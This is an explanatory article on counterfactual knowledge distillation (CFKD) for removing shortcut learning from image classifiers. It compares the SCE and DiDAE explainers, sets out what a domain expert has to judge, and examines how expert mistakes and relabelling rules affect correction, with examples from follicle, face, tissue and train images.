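The same study introduced the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), the explainer in the current version of CFKD. SCE uses a *diffusion model*, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It adds some noise to the image and uses the diffusion model to remove it in several steps. It then calculates the gradient back through those steps, which filters out much of the part of the gradient that would lead away from realistic images.

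Three older explainers also use diffusion models. At every step of the search, ACE adds noise to the current image and then removes it. DiME and FastDiME add noise only once, at the start, and steer the denoising with gradients from the student. SCE builds on ACE and differs from all three in how it smooths the student and how it varies its edits.

Some realistic images are still adversarial, and smoothing deals with these. A classifier's output has many small bumps, and a search that follows the local slope climbs the nearest one or gets stuck on a flat stretch. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood would help but takes too much computation. SCE therefore trains a second network, the *surrogate*, to imitate the student on blended and deliberately disturbed images, using activation functions chosen to make the surrogate's gradient smoother. The search follows this gradient but stops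 only when the student changes its prediction.

To keep the changes sparse, SCE penalises the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm). In the two-feature example, this sum is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 for the mixed route and 1.33 for changing s alone, so the penalty favours changing only s. SCE also resets parts of the image to their original pixels after every step. ACE does this only once, at the end, which can undo changes that the new prediction depends on.

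SCE uses a *lock* to produce varied counterfactuals. Once it has produced one, the lock restricts the next search to directions that differ from the first. On smiling faces, one edit covered the smile with heavy make-up and another drew a black outline around the face without touching the smile. For blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with gender, which revealed a shortcut.

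With the lock in place, there is often no counterfactual left to find. If s is locked in the example with logit c + 3s, the student changes its prediction only when c reaches 3, a value no realistic image has. Bender and colleagues usually obtained one or two distinct counterfactuals per image.

They also removed each part of SCE in turn on the artificial Squares dataset. They measured the effect on correction as *Gain*, the percentage of the classifier's errors that CFKD removes:

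| Version of SCE | Predictions changed | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4 |
| Without the lock | 98% | 89.0% | 89.9 |
| Without the sparsity mechanisms | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8 |
| Without smoothing | 2% | 50.0% | 0.0 |

Smoothing matters most, and the search almost never succeeds without it. The lock adds little to the correction, perhaps because Squares has only one shortcut and the first edit already finds it. A dataset with several unknown shortcuts would test the lock better.

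### How much the choice of explainer matters

In their 2025 study of CFKD, Bender and colleagues swapped SCE for each of the older explainers. Each dataset had 1,000 images and a correlation setting of 0.96. The table gives the average group accuracy (AGA) in percent after correction:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
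| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE improved the classifier on all three datasets. ACE matched SCE on Smiling but brought no improvement on the other two. DiME and FastDiME made the Camelyon17 classifier worse.

The cases with no gain probably have two causes. First, the explainer sometimes produces hardly any images. In the study that introduced SCE, ACE changed the student's prediction for only 3.4% of the Squares images. Second, an explainer can change the wrong feature. Bender and colleagues report that the older explainers are biased towards features that cover few pixels. On Squares, that feature is the small square, which is causal. The teacher then accepts the image as a true counterfactual, CFKD discards it, and the student's reliance on the background goes uncorrected. On Smiling, the small feature is the copyright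 tag, which is spurious, so the same bias may have helped ACE.

The losses on Camelyon17 probably come from adversarial images. When Bender and colleagues tested DiME on that dataset, only 44.6% of the changed predictions carried over to the second network. If invisible noise changes the student's prediction but the oracle still recognises the original class, the oracle reports a false counterfactual. CFKD then adds the noisy image to the training data, where it offers no information about the hospitals' colours.

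The results for the older explainers are also unstable. The table shows the Gain in three studies that measured correction on Squares. The middle column is converted from the AGA values above. The last column comes from an October 2026 study, described below, and gives the mean and standard deviation over four random seeds.

| Explainer | Study introducing SCE | 2025 study of CFKD | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
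| ACE | 0.0 | 0 | 38.8 ± 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0 | 69.1 ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 76 | 66.3 ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 89 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

The set-ups differed, for example in whether the student started from pretrained weights, so we shouldn't expect the scores to match exactly. But DiME went from useless to fairly good, and ACE's spread in the last column is as large as its mean, so a zero in a single run is weak evidence that an explainer can't work. SCE's score hardly changed, which is better evidence for it than any single comparison. However, all three studies come from the group that developed SCE, and the 2026 study ran the older explainers with their published default settings.

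### DiDAE: one edit instead of a search

SCE is slow because each step of its search sends the image forwards through the diffusion model and the gradient back. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), which replace the search with a single calculation.

DiDAE starts from a *foundation model*, a large network that others have already trained on a broad collection of images. It keeps this network frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. The foundation model turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, h. A *dictionary* supplies directions in the space of these lists, and each direction should correspond to one feature, such as hair colour. To edit an image along direction v, DiDAE first reads off its current position m on that direction and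 then calculates

h′ = h + (m′ − m) · v

The new position m′ is the highest or lowest value that occurs in the validation images. DiDAE picks the one that brings the student's prediction closer to the target, according to a linear approximation of the student fitted once beforehand. A diffusion model then decodes h′ into an image, using a second code extracted from the original image to preserve details that h doesn't determine, such as pose and texture.

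In the two-feature example, suppose c and s both range from −1 to 1. From (−1, −1), DiDAE would produce (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The student with logit c + 3s gives the first image a logit of 2, which changes its prediction, and the second a logit of −2, which does not. CFKD drops the second image and keeps the first, which is a false counterfactual well inside the minority group. But if the student weighs both features equally, with logit c + s, each image has a logit of exactly 0. Bender and colleagues saw this on the Blond dataset, where changing only hair colour or only gender left the other feature pointing to the original class, and whether the prediction changed was close to a coin toss.

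The table compares DiDAE with SCE. Speeds are in images per second on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Dataset | SCE speed | DiDAE speed | SCE Gain | DiDAE Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| Blond | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2 | 35.0 |

At these speeds, SCE takes about 14 hours to generate 1,000 images, while DiDAE takes 21 seconds on Squares, 70 seconds on Blond and 48 minutes on Camelyon17. DiDAE is therefore over 2,000 times faster on Squares but only 17 times faster on Camelyon17. Its decoder works at 256 × 256 pixels with 50 denoising steps on Camelyon17, compared with 64 × 64 pixels and 20 steps on Squares. On Camelyon17, FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE, at 0.43 images per second, but its Gain was only 15.3. These speeds exclude training the generative model, which is necessary for all of these explainers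 unless a suitable model already exists.

SCE corrects the classifier better on Squares, where the two features lie in different parts of the image. This suits SCE because it makes edits sparse by resetting regions of pixels. Hair colour and gender overlap more in a photograph, and a hospital's colour cast covers the whole tissue image, so resetting regions can't isolate these features. DiDAE's edits don't depend on where a feature is.

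DiDAE leads on the other two datasets, Blond and Camelyon17. The lead on Blond is fairly convincing, but the one on Camelyon17 could be partly luck. Bender and colleagues ran SCE only once on each dataset because each run takes days of computing. DiDAE's results are averages over four runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 on Blond and 10.0 on Camelyon17.

DiDAE also had information that SCE didn't. On Blond, its dictionary contained only two directions, which the researchers had derived from annotations of hair colour (the causal feature) and gender (the spurious one). Someone who can supply those annotations already knows the shortcut. On Squares, the researchers also trained the encoder to recognise the true brightness values. An unannotated dictionary did about as well there (78.2 against 79.2 in one run), but Squares is a very simple dataset. The fairest test of an unknown shortcut is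 Camelyon17, where an algorithm found 1,024 directions without annotations and DiDAE edited the two that most influenced the approximated student. However, that result also has the largest spread.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in the criteria for good counterfactual images. On Blond, 96.5% of SCE's changed predictions carried over to the second network, which should indicate high fidelity. But in randomly chosen images, SCE had often added masks and textures to the faces. A pattern that misleads every network trained on the same data passes the fidelity test without changing anything meaningful. Bender and colleagues therefore give most weight to Gain, followed by random samples of the images, and least to the scores for fidelity, sparsity and diversity.

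DiDAE can also help find a classifier's shortcut by searching a large public dictionary of directions. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, it ranked 6,144 directions by how often an edit changed the classifier's prediction. Rail tracks and graffiti came second and third, behind a direction that changed the car itself. Each direction comes with a set of before-and-after images, so an expert can judge a whole direction at once.

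The ranking counts only prediction changes that remain after decoding, because the linear approximation can be badly wrong. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, it predicted that one direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", would change 309 predictions. Only four of these changes remained once the images were decoded, run through the real classifier and checked to confirm that the intended feature had moved. For the direction representing water jets, the shortcut that the researchers had planted, the count fell from 444 to 92. Realism was also a problem on these photographs, as edits along the rail-track direction often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding or removing rails.

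### When the generative model learns the same bias

A laboratory usually trains the generative model on the images it has, and those contain the spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues did this in 2023 with faces in which a copyright tag matched hair colour perfectly. *DoubleGen* (2025) describes the general problem using the example of a model trained only on smiling faces, which also over-represents other attributes that are more common among people who smile. Only 117 of the 1,507 follicle images show small growing follicles, so a generative model may have trouble producing them. It may also learn to add rings whenever it makes a follicle larger.

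In the two-feature example, an extreme version of this bias would allow only images with c = s. The search from (−1, −1) would have to move along the diagonal. For the student with logit c + 3s, it would reach the 0.8 threshold at (0.35, 0.35), where both features have changed sign. The teacher would correctly call this a true counterfactual. CFKD would add no images, and feedback accuracy would be perfect even though the student still relied mainly on the shortcut.

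A milder bias can do the same if the search goes far enough. Suppose the generative model allows full movement along the diagonal but cuts movement across it to a quarter. The search then crosses the student's boundary at (−0.18, 0.06), which is still a false counterfactual. It reaches the 0.8 threshold at (0.11, 0.43), where c has changed sign too. So going well past the boundary helps when the generative model can vary the two features separately, but can hide the shortcut when the model can't.

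Checking that the model reproduces the training images well won't rule this out. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that generative models can produce the same distribution of images and still give different counterfactuals. One model might enlarge a follicle without changing the rings, while another might add a ring. CFKD needs only some images in which the follicle's size changes and the rings stay the same.

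In practice, generative models have often managed this. In the 2023 experiment, the tag faded in the altered images while the hair kept its colour, although the training images contained no such combination. CFKD also worked on Squares and Smiling with a perfect correlation. In these datasets the spurious feature is easy to separate from the causal one, because a tag in the corner or a plain background can change without affecting the rest of the image. Follicle size and cell layers are more closely connected, since a larger follicle has room for more layers. The 2023 follicle images did change in size without gaining layers, but the dataset included 155 large primordial follicles from which the model could learn that combination.

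Because generative models don't need class labels, a laboratory could partly remedy this by training one on all its unlabelled images, including those from other studies or hospitals where the correlation is weaker. It could also start from a model that someone else has trained on similar images. Bender and colleagues had to do this for Camelyon17, because a decoder trained from scratch on about 1,000 images didn't produce usable tissue images. They took a decoder already trained on other tissue images and trained it further on the biased set, which had no images from either minority group.

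## What the domain expert has to judge

For every counterfactual image, CFKD needs the teacher to decide whether the real class changed along with the student's prediction. This information has to come from outside the data, usually from someone who can tell the classes apart by looking. The explainer can't provide it, and neither can the training images if size and rings nearly always go together in them.

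### One question per pair

When a developer runs the 2023 version of CFKD with a human teacher, the program opens a simple web page. It shows an original image next to its counterfactual, with buttons for accepting or rejecting the change, and goes through the pairs one by one. Bender and colleagues illustrate the choice with two pairs of follicles:

- In the true counterfactual, a growing follicle has lost granulosa cells, and the student now classifies it as primordial.
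- In the false one, a primordial follicle has become bigger without gaining granulosa cells, and the student now classifies it as growing.

The expert judges only the class. Whether the size changed too makes no difference to the answer:

| What changed in the image | Real class | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rings only | Changed | True |
| Size only | Same | False |
| Rings and size | Changed | True |
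| Nothing visible | Same | False |

An expert could get the third row wrong by answering a different question, such as whether the student relied on size. It may well have, but the follicle now belongs to the other class, so adding the image with its original label would train the student on a wrong label. In the fourth row, faint noise changed the prediction, so "False" is the right answer even though the student learns little from such an image.

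With two classes, the expert just has to classify the altered image. In borderline cases, it helps to compare its rings directly with those in the original. With more classes, the two buttons can be misleading. Suppose the student mistakes muscle for another type of tissue, but the altered image shows a third type. The expert can't accept the change, but rejecting it would wrongly label the image "muscle".

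Some altered images belong to no class. In their October 2026 study, Bender and colleagues edited photographs of trains along a direction associated with rail tracks. The edit often left no train car in the picture, and the classifier labelled the empty track as a freight car. Their newer method for collecting judgements therefore includes a third answer, "out of distribution".

### What the expert needs to know

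The expert needs a clear criterion for the class, and even the follicle criterion is inconsistent. In the text of their 2025 study, Bender and colleagues require at least one additional layer of granulosa cells for a growing follicle, but in their illustration of the dataset, a single inner granulosa cell is enough. If an edit adds three loose cells inside the ring, the counterfactual is false by the first definition and true by the second. Two experts using different definitions would therefore give the student contradictory labels for the same kind of edit.

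The expert doesn't need to know about the size shortcut or about machine learning. After rejecting a few dozen swollen follicles, they would probably notice the pattern, which is useful in itself. The judges in the follicle experiment were the researchers, who had already found the shortcut, so the experiment didn't test how well someone unaware of it would do.

The expert must also be able to classify unusual combinations. Delzer and Bender assume that a practitioner could do this accurately, even for images from the minority groups. That is plausible for follicles, since anyone trained to count rings can count them in a follicle of any size. But histologists see large growing follicles far more often than small ones, and someone working quickly might use size as a cue, as the student does.

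Some classes aren't visible in an image. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, generated altered tissue images for a classifier of microsatellite instability, a genetic property of some colorectal tumours. They derived the true labels from counts of genetic events in each patient's tumour. A pathologist can say whether an altered image looks typical of such tumours, but can't reliably answer CFKD's question of whether the tumour in it would have the instability, however good the image is.

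### People, oracles and rules as teachers

Judging pairs one at a time is the most direct method and is precise, but it is slow, and Bender and colleagues consider it impractical for experiments that need thousands of judgements. Their 2023 study therefore also let a person judge many similar edits at once. For each pair, the program subtracts the original's latent code from the counterfactual's, which gives a list of numbers describing the edit. An algorithm called t-SNE then places the edits on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The expert looks at examples and draws boxes around the clusters where the class hasn't changed, and all edits outside the boxes count as true counterfactuals.

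This saves time if the clusters are clean. If the student makes many different kinds of mistake, or if the latent code mixes several features, true and false counterfactuals may end up next to each other. Delzer and Bender had trouble with such maps when they used the same software on heatmaps. t-SNE often arranged the images in a smooth gradient from one value of the spurious feature to the other, with no obvious boundary. UMAP gave sharper clusters but tended to split the majority group into several. Maps of edits may be easier to read than maps of heatmaps, since each point shows a change rather than a whole decision, but nobody has compared the two.

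An oracle removes the person altogether. If f_S is the student and f_O the oracle, the rule for a counterfactual image x̃ is:

discard x̃ if f_O(x̃) = f_S(x̃), otherwise add it to the training data

The oracle receives only the altered image, not the original. It gives the same answers every time and can judge thousands of images in minutes. But as Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023, it has no use outside experiments, because anyone with the unbiased data needed to train it would do better to train the actual classifier on those data.

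A rule based on a mask is another artificial teacher. The mask M has the value +1 for pixels where the causal feature is located and −1 everywhere else. The rule adds up the changes:

score = Σ M_i · |x_i − x̃_i|

A positive score means that most of the change happened in the causal region, so the rule classifies the counterfactual as true. On Squares, suppose the causal square covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels and each of its pixels brightens by 0.5, contributing +50. If each of the other 3,996 pixels changes by 0.01, they contribute about −40, and the total is about +10. If each changes by 0.02, the total is about −30 and the rule classifies the counterfactual as false, even though the square turned from dark to bright in both cases.

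The follicle dataset that Bender and colleagues released in 2025 includes masks for the causal and spurious features, so one could test the rule on it. Differences in follicle size would probably cause problems, because when a follicle swells, its ring moves outwards and the pixels in the ring's region change, even though the number of rings stays the same.

### How the teachers compare

The 2023 comparison used faces, with blond hair as the class and the brightness of the whole photograph as the spurious feature. Photographs of blond people were always brighter and those of others darker, by up to 24 levels out of 255. Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with an oracle, with a person judging pairs, and with a person selecting clusters. Test accuracy developed similarly with all three.

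The test was harder for people than it sounds, because brightening a photograph also makes hair look lighter. Even the researchers had trouble interpreting one of the edits. The person's answers were apparently still good enough, which fits the idea that a teacher only has to recognise the class. But recognising hair colour takes no special training, so the test provides little evidence about histologists.

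In 2025 the team compared four teachers on Squares: an oracle, a person, the mask rule and a control that accepted or rejected each image at random. They used one round of CFKD and a correlation of 0.6 between the square's brightness and the background's. If they calculated this correlation the same way as for their other datasets, where 98% minus 2% gives 0.96, the background matched the class in about 80% of the images.

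The oracle improved the student most, but the person and the mask rule also improved it. People can't read brightness as exactly as a network can, which may explain the oracle's lead. The random teacher reduced the student's performance to chance, so the improvement came from the judgements rather than from adding altered images alone.

The damage a random teacher does depends on how many of the student's counterfactuals are false. The teacher keeps half of the false counterfactuals, which are correctly labelled, along with half of the true ones, which end up with wrong labels. If every counterfactual were false, all the kept images would have correct labels and the random teacher would do no harm. The collapse on Squares therefore suggests that many of the counterfactuals were true, as one would expect with a fairly weak correlation. With a correlation of 0.96, the same control might have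 performed much better.

### How many judgements it takes

The teacher's workload varied widely across the published experiments. The times below assume ten seconds per pair, which is only a guess.

| Experiment | Judgements | Teacher | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles, 2023 | 3 rounds of 100 | People | 50 minutes |
| Faces, 2023 | Up to 5 rounds of 500 | Mostly oracle | 7 hours |
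| Faces with a perfect correlation, 2023 | Up to 12 rounds of 500 | Mostly oracle | 17 hours |
| Datasets of 1,000 images, 2026 reproduction | About 4,000 | Oracle | 11 hours |
| Follicles, 2026 reproduction | About 5,400 | Oracle | 15 hours |

The reproduction's totals include the validation images. CFKD needs judgements on these to calculate feedback accuracy, so a laboratory can't avoid this work entirely.

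Three hundred judgements may still be worth making. The two minority groups of follicles have 272 images in total, so adding 300 false counterfactuals would more than double that number. The 2023 faces experiments also drew a random sample for each round instead of altering every image. Nobody has measured how the correction improves with the number of judgements, and a laboratory would want to know that before booking a pathologist for two days.

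The expert doesn't need to see every image. In the October 2026 study, the program first dropped any pair whose original the student misclassified, any counterfactual that didn't change the prediction, and any that an outlier test marked as unrealistic.

### Judging directions instead of images

DiDAE can reduce the expert's work much more, because it edits images along a fixed set of directions. The program groups the altered images by direction and shows the expert one collage of before-and-after pairs for each group. The expert labels each direction as true, false or out of distribution, and that label applies to every image in the group.

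With Q directions, M classifiers and J altered images per direction, judging every pair takes Q × M × J decisions, while judging each direction once takes Q. For 2 directions, 3 classifiers and 500 images per direction, that is 2 decisions instead of 3,000. The labels also apply to another classifier built on the same foundation model, as long as it performs the same task. The task matters because a feature such as gender is spurious for classifying hair colour but causal for classifying gender.

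Judging a whole direction at once saves effort but causes errors when the direction mixes features. Suppose a direction is meant to change gender but also turns the hair blond in 150 of 500 images. If the expert labels the direction "false", CFKD adds all 500 images with their original labels, and 150 of these labels (30%) are wrong. If the expert labels it "true", CFKD discards all 500 images, including the 350 useful ones. An expert who judged each pair separately and made mistakes in 10% of cases would keep 315 useful images and only 15 mislabeled ones.

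Bender and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in the Gain on real photographs:

| Dataset | Oracle judges each image | People judge each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Blond | 32.7 | 20.9 |

The small difference on Squares is well within the variation between runs. The drop on Blond is probably real, since repeated runs with the oracle had a standard deviation of only 2.3. Bender and colleagues attribute the drop to less cleanly separated directions. Their explanation is convincing because, although the comparison also replaced the oracle with people, it is hard to misjudge a collage of people changing hair colour.

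Experts can also use collages to correct misleading names. In the dictionary used for the train photographs, an automatic procedure named one direction "bin". The before-and-after pairs showed that this direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. An expert who went by the name alone would probably have marked it as spurious.

### When the expert makes mistakes

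The experts' error rate on CFKD pairs is unknown, so this example assumes 10%. An expert judges 1,000 pairs at the start, when the student relies heavily on the shortcut, and another 1,000 after the student has improved. CFKD keeps only the images that the expert calls false.

| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| False counterfactuals | 800 | 200 |
| True counterfactuals | 200 | 800 |
| Kept with the right label | 720 | 180 |
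| Kept with the wrong label | 20 | 80 |
| Share of wrong labels | 2.7% | 31% |

The expert is equally careful both times, but the share of wrong labels grows more than tenfold. For an error rate e, with F false and T true counterfactuals, it is

share of wrong labels = eT / (eT + (1 − e)F)

If only 100 of the 1,000 were false, it would reach 50%. The other mistake, calling a false counterfactual true, does less harm because it throws away a useful image but adds no wrong label.

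In 2023, Bender and colleagues argued that CFKD is in principle as robust to a teacher's mistakes as ordinary training, because both use the same training objective and rely on human labels. This was about right for their 2023 algorithm, which kept every judged image and gave it the target label if the teacher accepted it and the original label otherwise. A teacher who misjudged 10% of the images would therefore mislabel 10% of them in every round. There is some evidence that CFKD tolerates such errors. The oracle for the 2023 faces classified 91% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and CFKD still brought the student's accuracy close to the oracle's.

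The argument doesn't carry over to the current version of CFKD, which discards the images that the teacher accepts. In ordinary training with 10% label errors, about nine correctly labelled images outweigh each mislabelled one. Current CFKD discards those nine, so the only true counterfactuals left are the ones the teacher rejected by mistake, and they all have the wrong label.

These wrong labels can also bring the shortcut back. Suppose the improved student relies on rings, and the explainer adds a second ring to a small primordial follicle, so that the image now shows a small growing follicle. If the expert overlooks the added ring, CFKD labels the image "primordial", which teaches the student that small follicles are primordial regardless of their rings.

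Keeping the images from earlier rounds limits the damage from wrong labels. The two rounds in the example add 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so 10% of the added labels are wrong, and the share is lower still when the original training images are included. The risk is greatest for someone who starts with a fairly good student or keeps adding rounds after most counterfactuals have become true.

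Real experts are also more likely to make mistakes on ambiguous images, such as follicles with a partial second ring. A student that has learned to count rings will change its prediction at about the point where the second ring is partly formed. Later rounds therefore probably contain more ambiguous images, and the experts' error rate may rise in those rounds, when errors matter most.

A second expert would help in those rounds. If CFKD kept an image only when two experts both called it false, and their errors were independent, the later round would keep 162 correctly labeled images and 8 wrongly labeled ones, an error rate of 4.7% instead of 31%. But this doubles the work, and two histologists are likely to misjudge some of the same follicles.

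### How little of the evidence comes from people

Oracles judged the images in nearly all the published tests, including the main comparisons on five datasets in 2025 and all nine of Delzer and Bender's CFKD runs. People acted as teachers in only a few:

| Test | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follicles, 2023 | 300 pairs | Explainer began to remove granulosa cells |
| Faces with a brightness shift, 2023 | Pairs and clusters | Similar to the oracle |
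| Squares, 2025 | Pairs, one round | Improved, but less than with the oracle |
| Squares and Blond, 2026 | Directions | Gain of 80.1 and 20.9 |
| Freight and passenger cars, 2026 | Four directions | Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2% |
| Fireboats and lifeboats, 2026 | Five directions | Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1% |

Only the follicle test needed specialist knowledge. After three rounds of judgements by the researchers, the explainer no longer just shrank growing follicles to make them primordial but tried to remove granulosa cells, as one would hope if the student had begun to use the rings. But this result is based on a few pictures, and Bender and colleagues describe the change only for growing follicles turning primordial. They couldn't measure accuracy in the usual way because they had no follicle data without the correlation between size and type.

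The later accuracy figures for follicles rely on an oracle that may not have been very good. Delzer and Bender trained their oracles on data with groups of equal size. If they drew such a set from the 1,507 follicles, it contained at most 4 × 117 = 468 images. A trained histologist might well be a better teacher, so the oracle results could understate what CFKD can do with follicles. For faces and squares, where unbiased data are plentiful, the oracle results are more likely to overstate it.

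Studies outside CFKD offer indirect evidence that doctors can work with altered images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish altered retinal images from real ones, and the images contained clinically meaningful information. This is encouraging because experts can apply their usual criteria to images that look real. However, AI researchers in the same study gave considerably different responses from the ophthalmologists (odds ratio 0.44, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60), so results with researchers as teachers may not hold for clinicians.

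Žigutytė and colleagues showed pathologists the transition from an original tissue image to its counterfactual and asked which features appeared or disappeared. They also ran a blinded test of whether the images looked real. Listing the changes is harder than judging whether the class is still the same. It helps explain a classifier, but it doesn't give the error rate that CFKD depends on. To measure that rate, several experts would have to judge the same pairs without knowing the shortcut. As related future work, Bender and colleagues list a blinded human study of unfiltered images from every explainer.

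## Relabelling, retraining and deciding when to stop

After the teacher judges the altered images, CFKD turns the judgements into training data. The rule for doing this changed between 2023 and 2026, which makes little difference in the first round but could matter more in later ones.

### The algorithm

CFKD starts with a trained student, its training images, an explainer, a teacher and a number of rounds. In the current version, one round goes like this:

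1. Take a training image x with label y and choose a target class other than y.
2. Let the explainer alter x until the student predicts the target class. Call the result x̃.
3. Ask the teacher whether the causal feature changed.
4. If it didn't, add x̃ to the training data with the original label y. If it did, discard x̃.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for all training images or a random sample of them.
6. Train the student on the original and added images together.
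7. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images with the updated student and have the teacher judge them to obtain the feedback accuracy.

The next round starts from the updated student and keeps the images added so far. After the last round, the developer keeps the version of the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

The original 2023 algorithm differs in step 4. Bender and colleagues added every counterfactual to the training data, giving false ones the original label and true ones the target label. A small primordial follicle that gained a second ring would have been labelled "growing".

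Later papers adopted the new rule at different times. In 2025, Bender and colleagues published pseudocode that adds only false counterfactuals, but their text still describes adding both true and false ones, so someone who followed the text would build the 2023 version. In the same month, Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, kept every counterfactual with the teacher's label. The workshop paper *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), Delzer and Bender, and the October 2026 study by Bender and colleagues all discard true counterfactuals.

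### What the new images do to the groups

Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets have 800 training images in groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392. If these were follicles, the correlation between type and size would be

r = (392 × 392 − 8 × 8) / (400 × 400) = 0.96

Suppose the explainer makes one counterfactual per image, 90% of them are false, and each false one changes only the size. The 392 small primordial follicles then produce 353 large ones, which keep the label "primordial". The other groups change in the same way:

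| | Before | Added | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small primordial | 392 | 7 | 399 |
| Large primordial | 8 | 353 | 361 |
| Small growing | 8 | 353 | 361 |
| Large growing | 392 | 7 | 399 |

The correlation falls to 0.05, so size now says almost nothing about type. For symmetric groups like these, if a share p of the images produces a false counterfactual, the new correlation is

r_new = r · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

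It would be 0.32 if half of the images produced one, and 0.58 if a quarter did. For the 1,507 real follicles, the same assumptions with p = 90% would reduce the correlation from 0.62 to 0.03.

This idealised calculation assumes that every search succeeds, that the teacher makes no mistakes, that generated images are equivalent to real ones, and that each false counterfactual moves the follicle across the cutoff between small and large. A follicle that swells only a little stays in its old group, although it still weakens the link between size and type.

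The success rate may also differ between the classes. If 90% of primordial follicles but 30% of growing ones produced a false counterfactual, the correlation would fall only to 0.28. The training data would become unbalanced, with 760 primordial and 520 growing follicles.

SPIRE, a method from *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), avoids this problem for images in which one object tends to accompany another. It calculates how many images to add so that the two objects become independent, and adds equal numbers with and without the main object. In the example above, independence would require 384 new images in each minority group. But the calculation depends on the group sizes, which CFKD users usually don't know.

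### What discarding true counterfactuals costs

Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because these typically fall into groups that already have many images. A student that relies on size will classify a small primordial follicle as growing only if the explainer enlarges it. If the explainer also adds a ring, the result is a large growing follicle, which is already common in the dataset.

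True counterfactuals also give a weaker training signal than false ones, because the student already classifies them correctly. If the explainer stops at a probability of 0.8, training pushes the student's output four times as hard for a false counterfactual as for a true one (0.8 versus 0.2).

The argument is less convincing once the student has improved. A student that relies on rings changes its prediction when a small primordial follicle gains a ring and stays small. The training data lack small growing follicles like the one this true counterfactual shows, but the current version discards it.

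The table shows the correlation after one round under each rule, with starting groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392 in every case. The column with 90% false counterfactuals resembles a first round, and the column with 20% resembles a later round.

| Images added | 90% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|
| Only false counterfactuals | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| All, if true ones change both features | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| All, if true ones change only the causal feature | 0 | 0 |

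If every counterfactual changes exactly one feature, keeping them all balances the groups perfectly, whatever the share of false ones. Keeping the true ones makes little difference in a first round, because discarding them also brings the correlation close to zero, but it could make a large difference in later rounds.

Keeping true counterfactuals makes even more sense when one class is rare, a problem Hackstein and Bender studied. One of their settings has 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the common one. Suppose they altered 1,000 randomly chosen images and half of the counterfactuals were true. Adding only the false ones would leave the ratio at 10 to 1, because they keep the labels of the original images. Adding all of them would reduce it to 2.5 to 1, because each true counterfactual of a common-class image is a new example of the rare class.

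Both rules have improved students in published experiments. Hackstein and Bender kept all counterfactuals, while Delzer and Bender kept only false ones. Both studies used the same explainer, SCE, but they addressed different problems and measured success differently, so their results don't show which rule is better. A developer who plans several rounds could discard true counterfactuals in the first round and keep them afterwards. Keeping them would also reduce the share of labels that are wrong because of expert error.

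### Last layer, whole network or a new network

Delzer and Bender retrained only the student's last layer, for up to 20 passes through the data. In a ResNet-18 with two classes, that layer has 1,026 adjustable weights, out of about 11 million in the whole network. It trains quickly and has little capacity to memorise images. But it can only use features that the earlier layers already compute, so retraining it won't help if none of those features responds to the number of rings.

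Retraining the whole network can create missing features, but it also allows a new shortcut. In the added images, large follicles are primordial and small ones are growing, which reverses the original link between size and type. If generated images are slightly blurrier than real ones, the network could learn to treat large follicles as growing in sharp images and as primordial in blurry ones. It would then fit all the training data but still misclassify real large primordial follicles.

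Retraining only the last layer makes the classifier less likely to learn such a conditional rule, unless the earlier layers supply a feature that combines blur and size. Another precaution would be to pass some original images through the generative model unedited and add the results to the training data with their usual labels. Blur would then no longer indicate that the size rule is reversed.

Delzer and Bender also mention training a new model from scratch. This removes anything the student memorised about the few minority images. But it takes longer, and the new network may learn a shortcut that the old student didn't use and that none of the counterfactuals would target.

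Experiments by Bender and colleagues in October 2026 give some indirect evidence on how much of the network to train. They used DiDAE, the fast explainer that edits images along fixed directions, to correct two kinds of student, a ResNet-18 and a *linear probe* (a single trainable layer on top of a frozen foundation model). The table gives the Gain for both, and for deleting the spurious direction from the frozen features and retraining the probe without new images.

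| Student and correction | Squares | Blond |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CFKD | 79.2 | 32.7 |
| Linear probe, CFKD | 84.7 | 70.6 |
| Linear probe, spurious direction deleted | 53.4 | 22.6 |

The probe had an advantage because it uses the same features that DiDAE edits, so it is a poor guide to how last-layer training would work for a ResNet-18, which has its own features. The comparison between the two corrections of the probe is fairer. Bender and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a foundation model spreads a concept such as gender over several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. Training on new images can make the probe ignore all of them.

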